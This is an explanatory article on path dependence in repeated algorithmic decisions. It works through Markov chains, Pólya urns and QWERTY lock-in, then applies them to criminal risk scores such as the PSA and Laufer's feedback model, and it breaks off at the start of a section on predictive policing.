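# Path dependence in algorithmic decision systems and the limits of long-run prediction

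## What it means for a decision to depend on history

An algorithmic decision system is software that turns a record about a person or place into a score, ranking or yes-or-no answer, which an official or company then acts on. Courts, police forces, lenders and schools use such systems, often repeatedly on the same people. Each new assessment then uses a record that partly results from earlier ones. This can lead to path dependence, in which the effect of early events on outcomes does not fade.

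Suppose a probation office scores Ana once a year as high-risk or low-risk. In the first year her file is nearly empty and the score could go either way. It comes out high-risk. The office therefore supervises her more closely, and her supervisor adds to her file two missed appointments that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. The second score uses that file, and the third uses the same file plus whatever followed from the second score.

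Ana's past affects her next score. It doesn't follow that the chance result of year one affects her permanently, or that nobody could have forecast where she would end up, though people often infer both. A score can depend heavily on the past and still reach the same long-run value whatever happened in year one. Some permanent effects are also easy to forecast. Explaining why requires a few terms and four toy models, each small enough to work by hand.

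### State, memory and the long run

The state of a model is the information it carries forward from one step to the next. If a model of Ana keeps only her latest score, its state has two possible values, high and low. A process is Markov when the current state contains all the past information that would help forecast the next state. In symbols, P(next | current state, all earlier states) = P(next | current state). If earlier history would still improve the forecast, the process is non-Markovian relative to that state.

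A process has memory if its next step depends on more than its current state. Path dependence concerns the long run. A process is ergodic when its long-run averages are the same regardless of where it starts or what happens early on, and it is path dependent when it is not ergodic. FindLaw's encyclopedia entry on path dependence uses the term for both ideas in neighbouring paragraphs, first for processes with memory and then for economic equilibria that depend on history. Much of the confusion in the subject comes from treating the two as equivalent.

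Page's (2006) essay *Path Dependence*, written to clarify the term for political scientists, distinguishes history's effect on the outcome in a given period from its effect on the long-run distribution of outcomes. The second implies the first, but not the reverse. Page then uses a standard result, the Ergodic Theorem, under which a Markov process settles into a single long-run distribution, wherever it began, if it has a finite number of states, a fixed rule for moving between them, and some route, however unlikely, from every state to every other. Anyone who argues that an early event had a permanent effect therefore has to identify which condition fails.

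### Four small examples

Suppose a person's chance of a high score next year depends only on their latest score. It is 0.7 if that score is high and 0.2 if it is low. If p is the chance of a high score this year, next year's chance is 0.7p + 0.2(1 − p), or 0.2 + 0.5p. This chance stays constant only at 0.4, and its distance from 0.4 halves each year. A person who starts high has chances of 0.7, 0.55 and 0.475 in the next three years, and a person who starts low has 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35. After ten years their chances differ by about a tenth of a percentage point, so the first score has almost no effect by then, even though each score strongly affects the next.

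Now suppose the office has three states: under review, cleared and flagged. Each year a person under review has a 0.5 chance of staying there, a 0.3 chance of moving to cleared and a 0.2 chance of moving to flagged. Nobody leaves the other two, which probability theorists call absorbing states. This is still a Markov chain, since a forecaster needs to know only the current state. It is also path-dependent, because a chance move in one year fixes a person's status permanently. In the long run, 60 percent of people under review end up cleared and 40 percent end up flagged. The economic historian David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, uses chains of this kind to correct the common belief that a process cannot produce path-dependent outcomes if its transition probabilities depend only on the current state.

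The third example reverses the combination. Let the chance of a high score be 0.2 plus 0.5 times the share of all past scores that were high. The chance now depends on every past score, so the process is non-Markovian when the state is only the latest score. Yet the share of high scores also settles at 40 percent. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025), a review of processes of this type, gives the general formula. Under a rule of the form a + b × share, with b below 1, the share approaches a/(1 − b), which here is 0.2/0.5. The distance to that value shrinks in proportion to n raised to the power −(1 − b), where n is the number of scores so far. With b at 0.5, halving the distance takes four times as many scores.

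The last example is the Pólya urn, which Eggenberger and Pólya introduced in 1923 to model processes such as the spread of infectious disease. An urn holds one red ball, representing a high score, and one black ball, representing a low one. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with an extra ball of the same colour, and repeats. For an observer who knows only the first result, the chance of red on any later draw, whether the second or the thousandth, is 2/3 if the first ball was red and 1/3 if it was black.

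The table compares the four by the gap, in percentage points, between the chance of a high result after a high first result and the chance after a low one. For the chain with absorbing states, "high" means flagged and "low" means cleared.

| Process | Markov, with the latest result as the state? | Path-dependent? | Gap at 2nd result | Gap at 11th | Gap at 101st |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state chain | Yes | No | 50 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
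| Chain with two absorbing states | Yes | Yes | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.2 + 0.5 × past share | No | No | 50 | 17.6 | 5.6 |
| Pólya urn | No | Yes | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

All four combinations occur, so neither property is evidence for the other. The two-state chain and the past-share rule both start with chances of 0.7 and 0.2 at the second score and end at 40 percent, but the past-share rule gets there more slowly. Under that rule, Ana's first score still changes the chance at her eleventh by nearly 18 percentage points, and a person on probation may never be scored eleven times. Page concedes that a process covered by the Ergodic Theorem can take so long to reach its equilibrium that the equilibrium is a meaningless prediction. "Not path-dependent" describes the limit, and a process that fits the description can still depend on its early history over a decade.

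In each of the first three examples, 40 percent of people also currently count as high-risk. An auditor who knows only that figure cannot tell whether those people will rotate out of the group next year, leave it gradually over decades or stay in it for life.

### The Pólya urn, worked out

Intuition about the urn is usually wrong, but its probabilities can be calculated exactly. The probability of drawing ten reds in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 10/11, which simplifies to 1/11. The probability of ten heads in a row from a fair coin is 1/1024. So among 1,100 people whose scores followed the urn, about 100 would have ten high scores in a row, compared with about one if the scores followed coin flips. Those 100 people would differ from the rest only in the luck of their draws and how those draws changed the urn.

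Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, gives the probability of any particular sequence of draws. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, a sequence of n draws with k reds has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences, so the probability of drawing k reds in any order is the product of the two, 1/(n + 1), whatever k is. After ten draws, every count of reds from 0 to 10 is equally likely, with probability 1/11, while ten coin flips land on exactly five heads about a quarter of the time.

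Only k and n appear in the formula. Three reds followed by a black have probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5, or 1/20. A black followed by three reds has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5, which is also 1/20. Probability theorists call such a sequence exchangeable, meaning that reordering the draws doesn't change the probability. This is why the gap in the table stays constant, since the thousandth draw depends on the first exactly as much as the second does. Because order makes no difference, Page denies that the urn is path-dependent and calls it "phat-dependent" (an anagram of "path"). David's definition includes the urn, because its long-run share depends on its history. The disagreement is about a word, but Page's distinction is useful in practice because it separates a system that uses only the number of a person's past arrests from one that uses when they happened.

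By the basic theorem, the share of red in an urn that starts with a red balls and b black ones converges with probability one to a random limit X. X has a beta distribution, with density proportional to x^(a−1) × (1 − x)^(b−1) for x between 0 and 1. When a = b = 1, the density is flat, so every limiting share is equally likely. Pemantle remarks that people outside probability theory often need a lengthy explanation of what a random limit is. Each run settles at some share of red, but that share varies from run to run. It might be 63 percent in one run and 12 percent in another, and the early draws largely determine it.

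The starting balls act as prior evidence. If an urn starts with one ball of each colour, drawing red first raises the expected final share of red from 50 percent to 67 percent. If it starts with fifty of each, the same draw under the same reinforcement rule raises the expected share only to 50.5 percent, and the final share will nearly always be between 40 and 60 percent. Similarly, early chance events affect a file much more when it contains little history.

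### The urn is Markov too

So far the state has been the latest result. If the state is instead the two counts, red and black, the Pólya urn becomes a Markov process, because the counts give the exact chance of the next colour and no further detail about the past would improve the prediction. The past-share rule becomes Markov in the same way. Adding a summary of the past to the state so that a process becomes Markov is called state augmentation. Whether a process is Markov therefore depends on how its state is defined, so a claim that a scoring system is non-Markovian needs to specify the state.

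Page points out that any process becomes trivially Markov if the state is its entire history, and rules this out by requiring a finite and fixed set of states. In practice, the question is how short a summary of the history will do, which depends on the resources a longer one would require in each application.

Augmenting the state does not remove path dependence. With counts as the state, the urn has infinitely many states and never returns to an earlier one, because the counts only rise. It therefore fails two conditions of the Ergodic Theorem. The past-share rule fails the same two conditions but still settles at 40 percent from any start. The theorem's conditions are sufficient for a single long-run distribution but not necessary, so determining whether a process that fails them is path-dependent requires another method.

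### Reading the long run off a curve

The urn function f gives the probability that an outcome occurs next, given its share x of the outcomes so far. The past-share rule has f(x) = 0.2 + 0.5x, and the Pólya urn has f(x) = x. Hill, Lane and Sudderth studied urns with arbitrary urn functions in 1980.

On a graph of f with x on the horizontal axis, the diagonal is the line where f(x) = x. If Ana's share of high scores is 0.3 and f(0.3) = 0.35, her next score is high with probability 0.35. That is more than her share so far, so her share rises on average. The share tends to rise where the curve lies above the diagonal and fall where it lies below. After n scores, the expected change is (f(x) − x)/(n + 1), so the steps shrink as the record grows. If f is continuous, the share always converges to a point where the curve meets the diagonal.

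Which crossing the share reaches depends on how the curve crosses the diagonal. Where the curve passes from above the diagonal to below it, reading left to right, the drift on both sides points towards the crossing, which attracts the share. Where it passes from below to above, the drift points away and the crossing repels the share. Pemantle gives theorems showing that an attracting crossing has a positive probability of being the limit, provided the process can get near it, and that a repelling crossing inside the square has probability zero, as long as the draws stay noisy. Chance eventually moves the share off a repelling crossing, and the drift carries it away. Franchini adds that the endpoints and points where the curve touches the diagonal without crossing it need separate treatment.

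In the earlier examples, the line 0.2 + 0.5x crosses the diagonal once, from above to below, at 0.4, so the process converges to 0.4 whatever its history. The Pólya urn's function is the diagonal itself, so every point is a resting point and none attracts or repels. The urn is therefore a borderline case, and a slight bend in the curve would eliminate its continuum of possible limits.

An urn function can also cross the diagonal more than once. In Pemantle's example, three past results are drawn at random, with replacement, and the next result matches their majority. The urn function is f(x) = 3x² − 2x³, an S-shaped curve that meets the diagonal at 0, 1/2 and 1. The middle point is unstable, so in the long run the share goes to 0 or 1, and early luck determines which. Franchini describes a version in which each new buyer consults three earlier purchases and follows the majority only with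 probability p. When p is at or below 5/6, the market ends up evenly divided regardless of early sales. Above 5/6, the even split becomes unstable and early luck has a lasting effect. At p = 0.9, for example, the market settles with one product at 85 percent and the other at 15.

Reinforcement, in which an outcome makes the same outcome more likely next time, is neither necessary nor sufficient for path dependence. In Friedman's urn, a variant from 1949, each draw adds some balls of the colour drawn and a smaller number of the other colour. Even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and only one of the other, the share of each colour converges to exactly one half in every run. Page gives an example with four colours, in which drawing red adds a maroon ball, maroon adds red, green adds brown and brown adds green. No colour reinforces itself, but if red and maroon are counted as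 one colour and green and brown as another, the process is an ordinary Pólya urn, with its random limit.

The slow convergence seen in the table is far worse in Friedman's urn. With those numbers, the typical distance from one half shrinks like n to the power −2/1001, so the urn must run more than 10^150 times as long as it already has to halve that distance. For practical purposes, early draws in that urn have permanent effects. An argument based on the limit is useful only if the process approaches the limit quickly enough.

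### Where the economic idea came from

The phrase "path dependence" became popular through economics. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) asks why keyboards still use a layout that took shape around 1873, when the inventor Christopher Latham Sholes and then the mechanics at E. Remington and Sons were trying to stop typebars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, there were not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rival designs without the jamming problem were already coming onto the market. Then touch typing appeared, taught from the beginning on Remington's layout. Employers bought machines that matched the typists they could hire, typists learned the layout that employers had, and retraining people cost more than altering machines. By the decade from 1895 to 1905, even makers of typewriters with quite different mechanisms were offering QWERTY.

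David describes this competition as a generalised Pólya urn, with each typist's choice as a draw. Reinforcement is stronger in this version than in the original urn, and one colour's share tends to 100 percent with probability one, but nobody can predict which colour. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) gives a more general model. Technologies that improve as more people adopt them have increasing returns, and "random" early events can lock an economy in to one of them. The winner is not necessarily the most efficient, and the usual knowledge of supply and demand is not enough to predict it.

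David went further and wrote that the industry had standardised on "the wrong system", citing U.S. Navy experiments in which typists retrained on the rival Dvorak keyboard repaid the cost within ten days. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis object to this claim in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, where they sort claims of path dependence into three degrees. In the first, an early choice persists but does no harm, like the side on which someone parts their hair. In the second, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known at the time. Only the third is an avoidable error, because people had the information to choose a better, feasible alternative. They argue that the first two are everywhere and make the third seem more plausible than it should. They regard the evidence on QWERTY as highly problematic.

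David replied in 2000 that the three degrees rank outcomes by efficiency, so they can't establish whether a process is path-dependent, which is a matter of its dynamics. He uses "lock-in" to mean only that a system has entered a region it will not leave without an outside push, whether that region is good, bad or indifferent. He adds that the high cost of escaping today may result from an earlier choice that someone could have made differently at little cost.

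David's point that we can call a process path dependent without judging whether its outcome is efficient is right, and it is compatible with Liebowitz and Margolis's correct warning that persistence does not prove a mistake. Their warning also applies to repeated scoring. If Ana is still rated high-risk in year ten, the first score may have caused that, or it may have been correct. The label's persistence is equally consistent with both explanations, so a critic who calls the label an error needs evidence about what would have happened to her with a different first score.

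### Four sources of unpredictability

Liebowitz and Margolis also associate path dependence with unpredictable outcomes. David rejects this because some non-ergodic processes are predictable. For example, if the yearly chances in the chain with two absorbing states change from 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.49 for cleared and 0.01 for flagged, the chain is just as path-dependent as before, but a forecaster who predicts "cleared" for everyone under review will be right 98 percent of the time. Forecasts can fail for four reasons, which call for different remedies.

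The purest case of dependence on history is a process whose long-run limit is random. Before the first draw from a Pólya urn with one ball of each colour, the final share of red is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Only draws from that urn can improve the forecast, and they do so fairly soon. After 100 draws of which 70 were red, the urn behaves like a new one that starts with 71 red balls and 31 black, so the limit has a beta distribution with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of about 0.045. The early draws still have a permanent effect, but the forecast is now good because that effect can be observed.

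Sensitivity to early events causes a different problem. In the majority-of-three urn, the final share can only be 0 or 1, and the first few draws strongly affect which one occurs. Starting from one ball of each colour, a single red draw raises the chance of drawing red next from 50 to 74 percent, and a second raises it to 84 percent. Someone who knows the rule but not the first draws is missing the most informative part of the record. Page distinguishes this from sensitivity to initial conditions in chaos theory, which applies to deterministic systems. In the urn, early draws change the odds but don't determine the outcome.

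Different causes can produce statistically identical score histories. Suppose scores have no effect on anyone. Each person has a fixed chance of a high score, drawn once from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and all of that person's scores are independent draws with that chance. Franchini notes that the resulting sequences have exactly the same probabilities as those from a Pólya urn with one ball of each colour. The first case is pure heterogeneity, meaning lasting differences between people that exist whatever decisions are made about them. The urn is pure state dependence, meaning that past outcomes cause later ones. No quantity of undisturbed score histories can separate the two, and without interference they give the same forecast: a person with eight high scores out of ten has a 75 percent chance of another. The forecasts differ if someone erases that person's file. Under the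 urn, the chance of a high score returns to 50 percent, whereas people with fixed chances and the same record would still score high 75 percent of the time, on average. Predicting the effect of a reform therefore requires knowledge that the record alone does not contain.

The fourth source, perhaps the most common in practice, is a change in the rule itself, which every calculation above assumed was fixed. David's example is microwave transmission, which in the 1950s began to undermine a regulatory regime for American telephones that had looked settled. A scoring rule can change overnight, when a legislature amends a statute or a vendor ships a new version. If the probation office changes the 0.2 in the two-state chain to 0.1, the long-run share of high scores falls from 40 percent to 25, and nobody could have predicted that fall from earlier scores, however many they had.

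## Criminal risk scores applied repeatedly to the same person

A defendant in the United States may receive one risk score at a bail hearing, another at sentencing and more in prison and on parole, and the process may repeat after another arrest. These scores use criminal history, which is partly the result of the courts' earlier decisions. Benjamin Laufer modelled the sequence as a Pólya urn, in which early luck has permanent effects. How well this model describes a court depends on what the scores count and for how long.

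### What the scores count, and for how long

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), developed by the philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures, covers the period between an arrest and the end of the case. Courts use it to estimate whether a released defendant will miss a court date, be arrested again or be arrested again for violence. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works*, each locality writes its own table matching scores to release conditions, and the tool does not replace the judge's discretion.

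Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) assigns points for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, then converts each total to a score from 1 to 6. Suppose police arrest Ben, who is 30 and has no record, for shoplifting. He has no points on either scale, so he scores 1 on both. He cannot pay bail, spends 20 days in jail and pleads guilty in return for a sentence of time served. At his next arrest, he has one point on the new-arrest scale for a misdemeanour conviction and two for a past sentence to incarceration. Arizona Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) counts a sentence of 14 days or more even if the person was only credited with time served. His three points convert to a score of 3. Had the judge released him on the first night and the prosecutor later dropped the case, he would still score 1.

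One missed court date in the past two years adds two points to the missed-dates scale and one to the new-arrest scale. Two or more add four points to the missed-dates scale and two to the new-arrest scale. Someone who misses hearings in two cases scheduled for the same hour has missed two dates, and a date counts as missed even if the defendant reports having been in hospital. Missed dates more than two years old add a single point to the missed-dates scale, however many there were, and nothing to the new-arrest scale. Convictions have no such time limit and count until a court overturns or expunges them.

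Most of the conviction items are yes-or-no, so a second misdemeanour conviction adds nothing to the first. Only violent convictions are counted, and the count stops at three. On the new-arrest scale, the items that never expire can add at most 6 of the 13 possible points, which converts to a score of 4. The other points come from being under 23, having another charge pending and having recently missed court, all of which are temporary. Ben already has half the permanent maximum after one shoplifting case.

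Pennsylvania's sentencing risk tool and its sentencing guidelines treat old convictions differently. According to Pennsylvania Code's *Preliminary provisions*, the tool uses the number of prior convictions, with no stated expiry, and may use juvenile findings that have lapsed under the guidelines. Under Pennsylvania Code's *Prior record score*, the guidelines drop most misdemeanours ten years after conviction, most felonies after 15 crime-free years and crimes of violence after 25. For felonies, the period starts at release from confinement, so a longer sentence also delays the lapse of the conviction. The judge may still consider a lapsed conviction.

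The Federal Bureau of Prisons' scoring form for men gives violent incidents less weight as they age. A serious violent incident adds seven points to a prisoner's general score if it happened in the last five years, six after five years, four after ten and two after fifteen, and the points never drop to zero.

The Sentencing Project's *Re-Punished for the Past* finds that criminal records add an average of two years and ten months to sentences of ten years or more in Pennsylvania, while Maryland's guidelines recommend an average increase of eleven years and seven months. In 2023, Pennsylvania reduced the weight its guidelines give to criminal records. The state's risk tool is much milder than its guidelines. It classifies about 18 percent of people as low-risk and 4 percent as high-risk, and for both groups it recommends only that the judge obtain more information.

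### Laufer's urn

Laufer (2020), in *Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments*, reduces each assessment to one label, high-risk or low-risk. His example is a parole officer who uses a score at every meeting to decide whether to impose a curfew. The curfew limits the parolee's job opportunities, which makes unlawful behaviour more likely, and the next score reflects that.

In the model, the chance of a high label is a weighted average of the previous chance and the previous label, with a high label counting as 1 and a low one as 0. The formula is pᵢ = γᵢ pᵢ₋₁ + (1 − γᵢ) Xᵢ₋₁, where p is the chance, X is the label and γᵢ = i/(i + 1). If a person starts at 0.5 and the first label is high, the second chance is 2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 1, or 0.67. If the second label is low, the third chance is 3/4 × 0.67 + 1/4 × 0, or 0.5. Successive labels have weights of 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on when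 they are added, because Laufer reasons that one more label should matter less for a person with a long history.

This is a Pólya urn in different notation, with k extra balls added at each draw. If B of the urn's n balls stand for a high label, the chance of a high label is p = B/n. After the next draw, the chance becomes (B + kX)/(n + k), which equals p × n/(n + k) + X × k/(n + k). The new chance is therefore a weighted average of the old chance, p, and the newest label, X, and the label's weight, k/(n + k), falls as n grows. With one ball of each colour at the start and k = 1, the first three labels have weights 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, as in Laufer's formula.

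The number k, which need not be whole, measures how strongly each decision affects later ones. Laufer tries values of 0.1, 1 and 10, starting everyone at a chance of 0.5 in each case. The basic urn theorem implies that a person's chance settles at a random limit. Here that limit has a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 1/k and a standard deviation of half the square root of k/(k + 2).

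| Strength k | Chance of a high label after one high label | Standard deviation across people after 5 labels | Long-run standard deviation | People ending below 0.1 or above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.05 | 0.11 | under 0.001% |
| 1 | 67% | 0.24 | 0.29 | 20% |
| 10 | 92% | 0.45 | 0.46 | 81% |

At k = 0.1, nearly everyone stays in the middle. At k = 10, four in five people end up being rated high-risk either almost always or almost never, even though they started out identical.

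The population average stays the same. If a person's chance is now p, the expected value of the next chance is also p, so half of all labels are high in every round, whatever k is. In his undergraduate thesis, *Compounding Injustice*, Laufer (2019) infers that if one racial group starts with a chance of 0.6 and another with 0.5, the ten-point gap persists but doesn't widen, which limits his own argument. This feedback preserves an initial disparity between groups and magnifies only the differences between individuals.

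Laufer adds a bias to every assessment to produce a widening gap. In his simulation, a weight of 0.01 pushes Black defendants towards a high label and white defendants towards a low one. If both groups start with a 0.5 chance of a high label, the average gap after n further assessments is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is one point after the first and nearly ten points after the tenth. This result is serious because a validation study could easily miss a one-point bias. Laufer also concludes that the chances converge to 1 for Black people and 0 for white people. His formula cannot be run that far with the shrinking weights of his main model, because the weight on the latest label, 1/(i + 1) − 0.01, turns negative at the hundredth assessment.

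### What a one-shot test can detect

One-shot validation tests a score's accuracy or fairness on a single decision with a short follow-up. Laufer's examples include a study that followed probationers for 18 months and another that followed 975 people for 12 months after their release in New Jersey. Pennsylvania's sentencing tool defines recidivism as a rearrest within three years that leads to a conviction. Laufer argues that such tests treat risk as a fixed quantity and therefore miss how a score affects the person's later scores.

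The urn supports an even stronger criticism than his. Suppose an evaluator waits until each person's chance of a high label has settled, then uses it to guess whether their next label will be high. The guesses will be right 59 percent of the time at k = 0.1, 75 percent at k = 1 and 94 percent at k = 10. The chances will also be perfectly calibrated, since people with a 70 percent chance get a high label 70 percent of the time. So the tool with the strongest feedback gets the best validation result, even though the people it scores did not differ when it was first used.

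That calculation depends on an ambiguity in Laufer's model, which uses p for both the chance of a high label and the person's propensity to offend. Real validation studies compare labels with rearrests. If a high label leads to lost jobs or closer surveillance, and these produce rearrests, then the outcome rises along with the score and the test cannot detect the feedback. But if a high label on file only makes another high label more likely, while conduct and policing stay the same, high-labelled people would have no more rearrests than anyone else, and an ordinary one-shot test would show that the score was useless. Laufer's charge therefore holds only for feedback that changes arrests.

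Laufer cites a few studies that score the same people more than once to see whether changes in a person's score improve prediction. Even if these changes improve prediction, that does not show whether the first score helped cause the second.

### How well the urn fits the tools

Laufer acknowledges that nobody faces a hundred evenly spaced assessments, but when feedback is strong, a few are enough to produce nearly all of the eventual spread between people. At k = 10, five labels produce 98 percent of it. At k = 0.1, they produce less than half, but the eventual spread is small.

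The order of events is a bigger problem for the urn model, in which only the totals matter. The PSA gives a missed court date less weight once it is two years old. Laufer concedes this in a footnote but replies that algorithms mostly use aggregate numbers of past events, such as felonies and misdemeanours. The PSA mostly doesn't use such totals. Under its scoring manual, a person gets one point for felony convictions, whether they have one or ten.

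The PSA also lacks the urn's symmetry, in which a low label reduces the chance of a high one next time. No good result subtracts a point from a PSA score, so a defendant who attends every hearing and stays out of trouble can only wait for the temporary items to lapse. The permanent items never lapse, which makes them more like the absorbing states of the chain in which nobody leaves "flagged" than like an urn. Without them, the PSA's record of a defendant's history would consist of a few items that expire, and the effect of early events would fade as long as no outcome was ever certain. Path dependence in the PSA therefore comes from convictions and sentences to incarceration, and the cap of six points limits it.

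Judges can depart from the score, which Laufer partly allows for by making each label random. But some of the feedback he attributes to risk scores would remain if courts abandoned them. A judge who ignored the PSA would still convict and sentence people, and the convictions would still go on their records. As Laufer points out, three-strikes laws and sentencing tables make punishment depend on earlier punishment without any algorithm.

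Nobody has estimated k for a real court, and Laufer describes his results as purely theoretical. The effects of the values he tries range from nearly harmless to drastic, so a court cannot judge from the model alone how serious the problem is.

### The Philadelphia regression

Laufer's thesis contains some evidence from real cases. He collected the first 12,066 case summaries filed in 2011 in Philadelphia's Court of Common Pleas, which tries felonies, and ran his main regression on 6,215 cases. The regression relates the length of a person's maximum sentence to the prison sentences the person later accumulated, up to two years after the end of the minimum term. He controlled for age, sex, race, offence severity, prior arrests and convictions, and PSA scores he reconstructed from the files.

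Each extra day of sentence was associated with 0.129 more days of later sentences (standard error 0.025), or about 47 more days for each extra year. Laufer worried that judges might be responding to details of the crime that his controls missed, so he repeated the analysis on 1,473 people whose only conviction was for the same drug-dealing offence. The estimate fell to 0.094 and remained statistically significant.

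The main regression has an R-squared of 0.008, so the sentence and all the controls together account for less than one percent of the variation in later sentences. There could still be a real average effect, but the regression is almost useless for forecasting what will happen to any one defendant. The low R-squared also weakens the causal interpretation, which requires the controls to capture the differences in risk that judges respond to. Controls that explain so little of who returns to prison probably don't capture those differences.

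The drug-only analysis compares people with the same charges, but they can still differ in other ways. If a judge gives a longer sentence because of signs of trouble that the docket doesn't record, those signs may also predict more crime later. Laufer names juvenile history as one such factor, since he could not see juvenile records. He also measures the first sentence by its maximum and later ones by their minimums. Adding a day to the maximum doesn't mean the person serves another day, so his statement that an extra day in prison leads to more than one extra day over a lifetime goes beyond the regression. When he extended the follow-up from one year to five, the estimate became smaller and less certain, the opposite of what one would expect if sentences compounded.

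### Judges assigned by chance

Comparing defendants who were assigned to different judges is a better way to deal with confounding. Some courts assign judges or magistrates to bail hearings by rota, and some of them detain far more people than others. The assignment doesn't depend on a defendant's character, so the people who see a strict judge resemble those who see a lenient one. Suppose the strict judge detains 50 people in 100 and the lenient judge 40, and the strict judge's defendants have 1.4 more convictions per 100. If the judges affect convictions only through detention, the ten extra detentions caused the 1.4 extra convictions, which means detention raised the conviction rate by 14 percentage points. The estimate applies to borderline defendants, whose detention depended on which judge they saw.

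Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018), in *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, applied this method in Philadelphia and Miami. They found that detention makes conviction more likely, mostly because more defendants plead guilty. It also reduces formal employment but has no net effect on future crime. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, release lowered the probability of being found guilty by 14 percentage points and of pleading guilty by 10.8 points. Stevenson's *Distortion of Justice* (2018) also used data from Philadelphia, where the bail magistrates make no other decisions in the case. It estimated a smaller effect on conviction of 6.2 points, compared with an average conviction rate of 49 percent.

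These results support the story of Ben and the shoplifting charge. Detention leads some people to plead guilty who would not otherwise have been convicted, and a conviction adds points to their next PSA. Their scores rise even though, on average, they commit no more crime. But for every hundred borderline defendants whom judges detain, detention produces only between six and fourteen extra convictions, so for most of them it makes no difference to whether they are convicted.

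Dobbie and colleagues found that detention has no net effect on crime, but Laufer's thesis cites work by Leslie and Pope in New York City as evidence that detention increases rearrests after the case has ended. Both results could be correct, because people have few opportunities to offend while detained, and that can offset an increase later.

Studies also disagree about how prison sentences affect people's later behavior and imprisonment. Laufer reports a 2017 Michigan study by Harding and colleagues that used the random assignment of judges and found that a prison sentence raised the probability of later imprisonment by 18 to 19 percent. An earlier review by Nagin and colleagues found no effect on reoffending or a mild increase. Camp and Gaes compared 561 California prisoners with the same assessed risk who went to prisons of different security levels, and found that both groups were equally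 likely to be punished for misconduct. The studies probably disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. Bhati and Piquero found that prison had little effect on offending, and most returns to prison in their data were for violating conditions such as those of parole. A person can go back to prison more often without committing more crime, and a risk tool that uses past incarceration will still raise that person's score.

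Estimates from borderline cases may not hold for everyone else. Albright (2025), who studied a Kentucky programme that automated release for some defendants between 2013 and 2017, warns that results based on differences between judges may not generalise to reforms that eliminate money bail for a large share of defendants. The Philadelphia and Miami studies also measure convictions, crime and employment after only one decision, but estimating k would require following the same people to their next scores.

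### Identical records from opposite causes

Even long histories of scores would not by themselves show how strong the feedback is. Franchini notes that the Pólya urn is equivalent to people with fixed chances, and the same equivalence applies to Laufer's model at k = 1.

In one hypothetical city, everyone starts out identical and labels follow Laufer's urn with k = 1. The earlier formula for the Pólya urn gives a particular sequence of n labels, h of them high, a probability of h!(n − h)!/(n + 1)!. In a second city, labels have no effect, and each person has a fixed propensity θ, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A person with propensity θ receives the same sequence with probability θʰ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʰ. Integrating this over θ from 0 to 1 gives the average probability, which is also h!(n − h)!/(n + 1)!.

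For example, the chance of scoring high, high, then low in the first city is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12. In the second city, it is the integral of θ²(1 − θ) from 0 to 1, which is 1/3 − 1/4, or 1/12. The chances are equal even though the scores created all the differences in risk in the first city and only revealed existing differences in the second.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that if the order of yes-or-no results never affects their probability, however long the sequence becomes, then the results have exactly the same probabilities as independent draws with a fixed but unknown chance. Every urn of Laufer's type therefore has an equivalent model in which labels have no effect. For k = 10, that model is a population where four in five people have a propensity below 0.1 or above 0.9. For k = 0.1, nearly everyone's propensity is close to 0.5. Score histories can show how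 widely people's chances vary, but a wide spread could come from strong feedback acting on identical people or from large differences between people with no feedback.

The equivalence fails when the order of labels matters, as it does with real tools, so real records contain a little more information. If propensities were fixed, two people with the same number of high labels would have the same outlook whether those labels were recent or old. Finding that recent labels predict more than old ones would therefore refute the fixed-propensity explanation. It wouldn't show that labels cause anything, because people also grow older, recover from addictions and find jobs, and these changes make recent events more informative too.

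### Changing one early label

Separating the two explanations requires changing a label for reasons unrelated to the person. Suppose a court decides by lot which borderline first-time defendants to treat as high-risk. If propensities are fixed and labels have no effect, the defendants treated as high-risk and the rest will have the same rate of high-risk labels at the next assessment. In the urn model, the rates will differ by k/(k + 2), which is 5 percentage points at k = 0.1, 33 points at k = 1 and 83 points at k = 10. If the measured gap is g, then k = 2g/(1 − g).

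The experiment would need about 35 people in each group to detect strong feedback (k = 1), but about 1,700 to detect weak feedback (k = 0.1), by the usual standard of an 80 percent chance of finding a real effect at the 5 percent significance level. Courts may be unwilling to decide at random who is released, but the rota of bail judges already does something similar. A researcher could compare the later scores of people who happened to see a strict judge after their first arrest with those of people who saw a lenient one.

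One follow-up would not be enough to show path dependence, because the gap might close slowly, as it does under the past-share rule. The researcher would have to keep measuring it. A first label can affect later assessments by changing how officials treat someone or by staying in the file for the next assessor to see. Separating these effects requires a second experiment that changes only the record and keeps the treatment the same. The discussion of credit scores covers the removal of records, and a later section covers methods for whole sequences of decisions.

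Luck and pre-existing differences can both contribute to the variation in people's long-run chances. Suppose those chances have a standard deviation of 0.29 around an average of 0.5, as in the pure urn with k = 1, but the experiment finds a gap of 15 points instead of 33. If the same k applies to everyone, about 35 percent of the variance between people comes from the luck of their labels, and the other 65 percent comes from differences that existed before anyone scored them.

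## Predictive policing and where patrols are sent

Predictive policing is the use of statistical forecasts, based on police records, to decide where to patrol. The best-known system came from PredPol, an American company founded in 2012. Its software listed the small areas of a city where it forecast the most crime for the next shift. Officers who patrol one of those areas may find an offence that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, and the new record then raises the forecast for that area.

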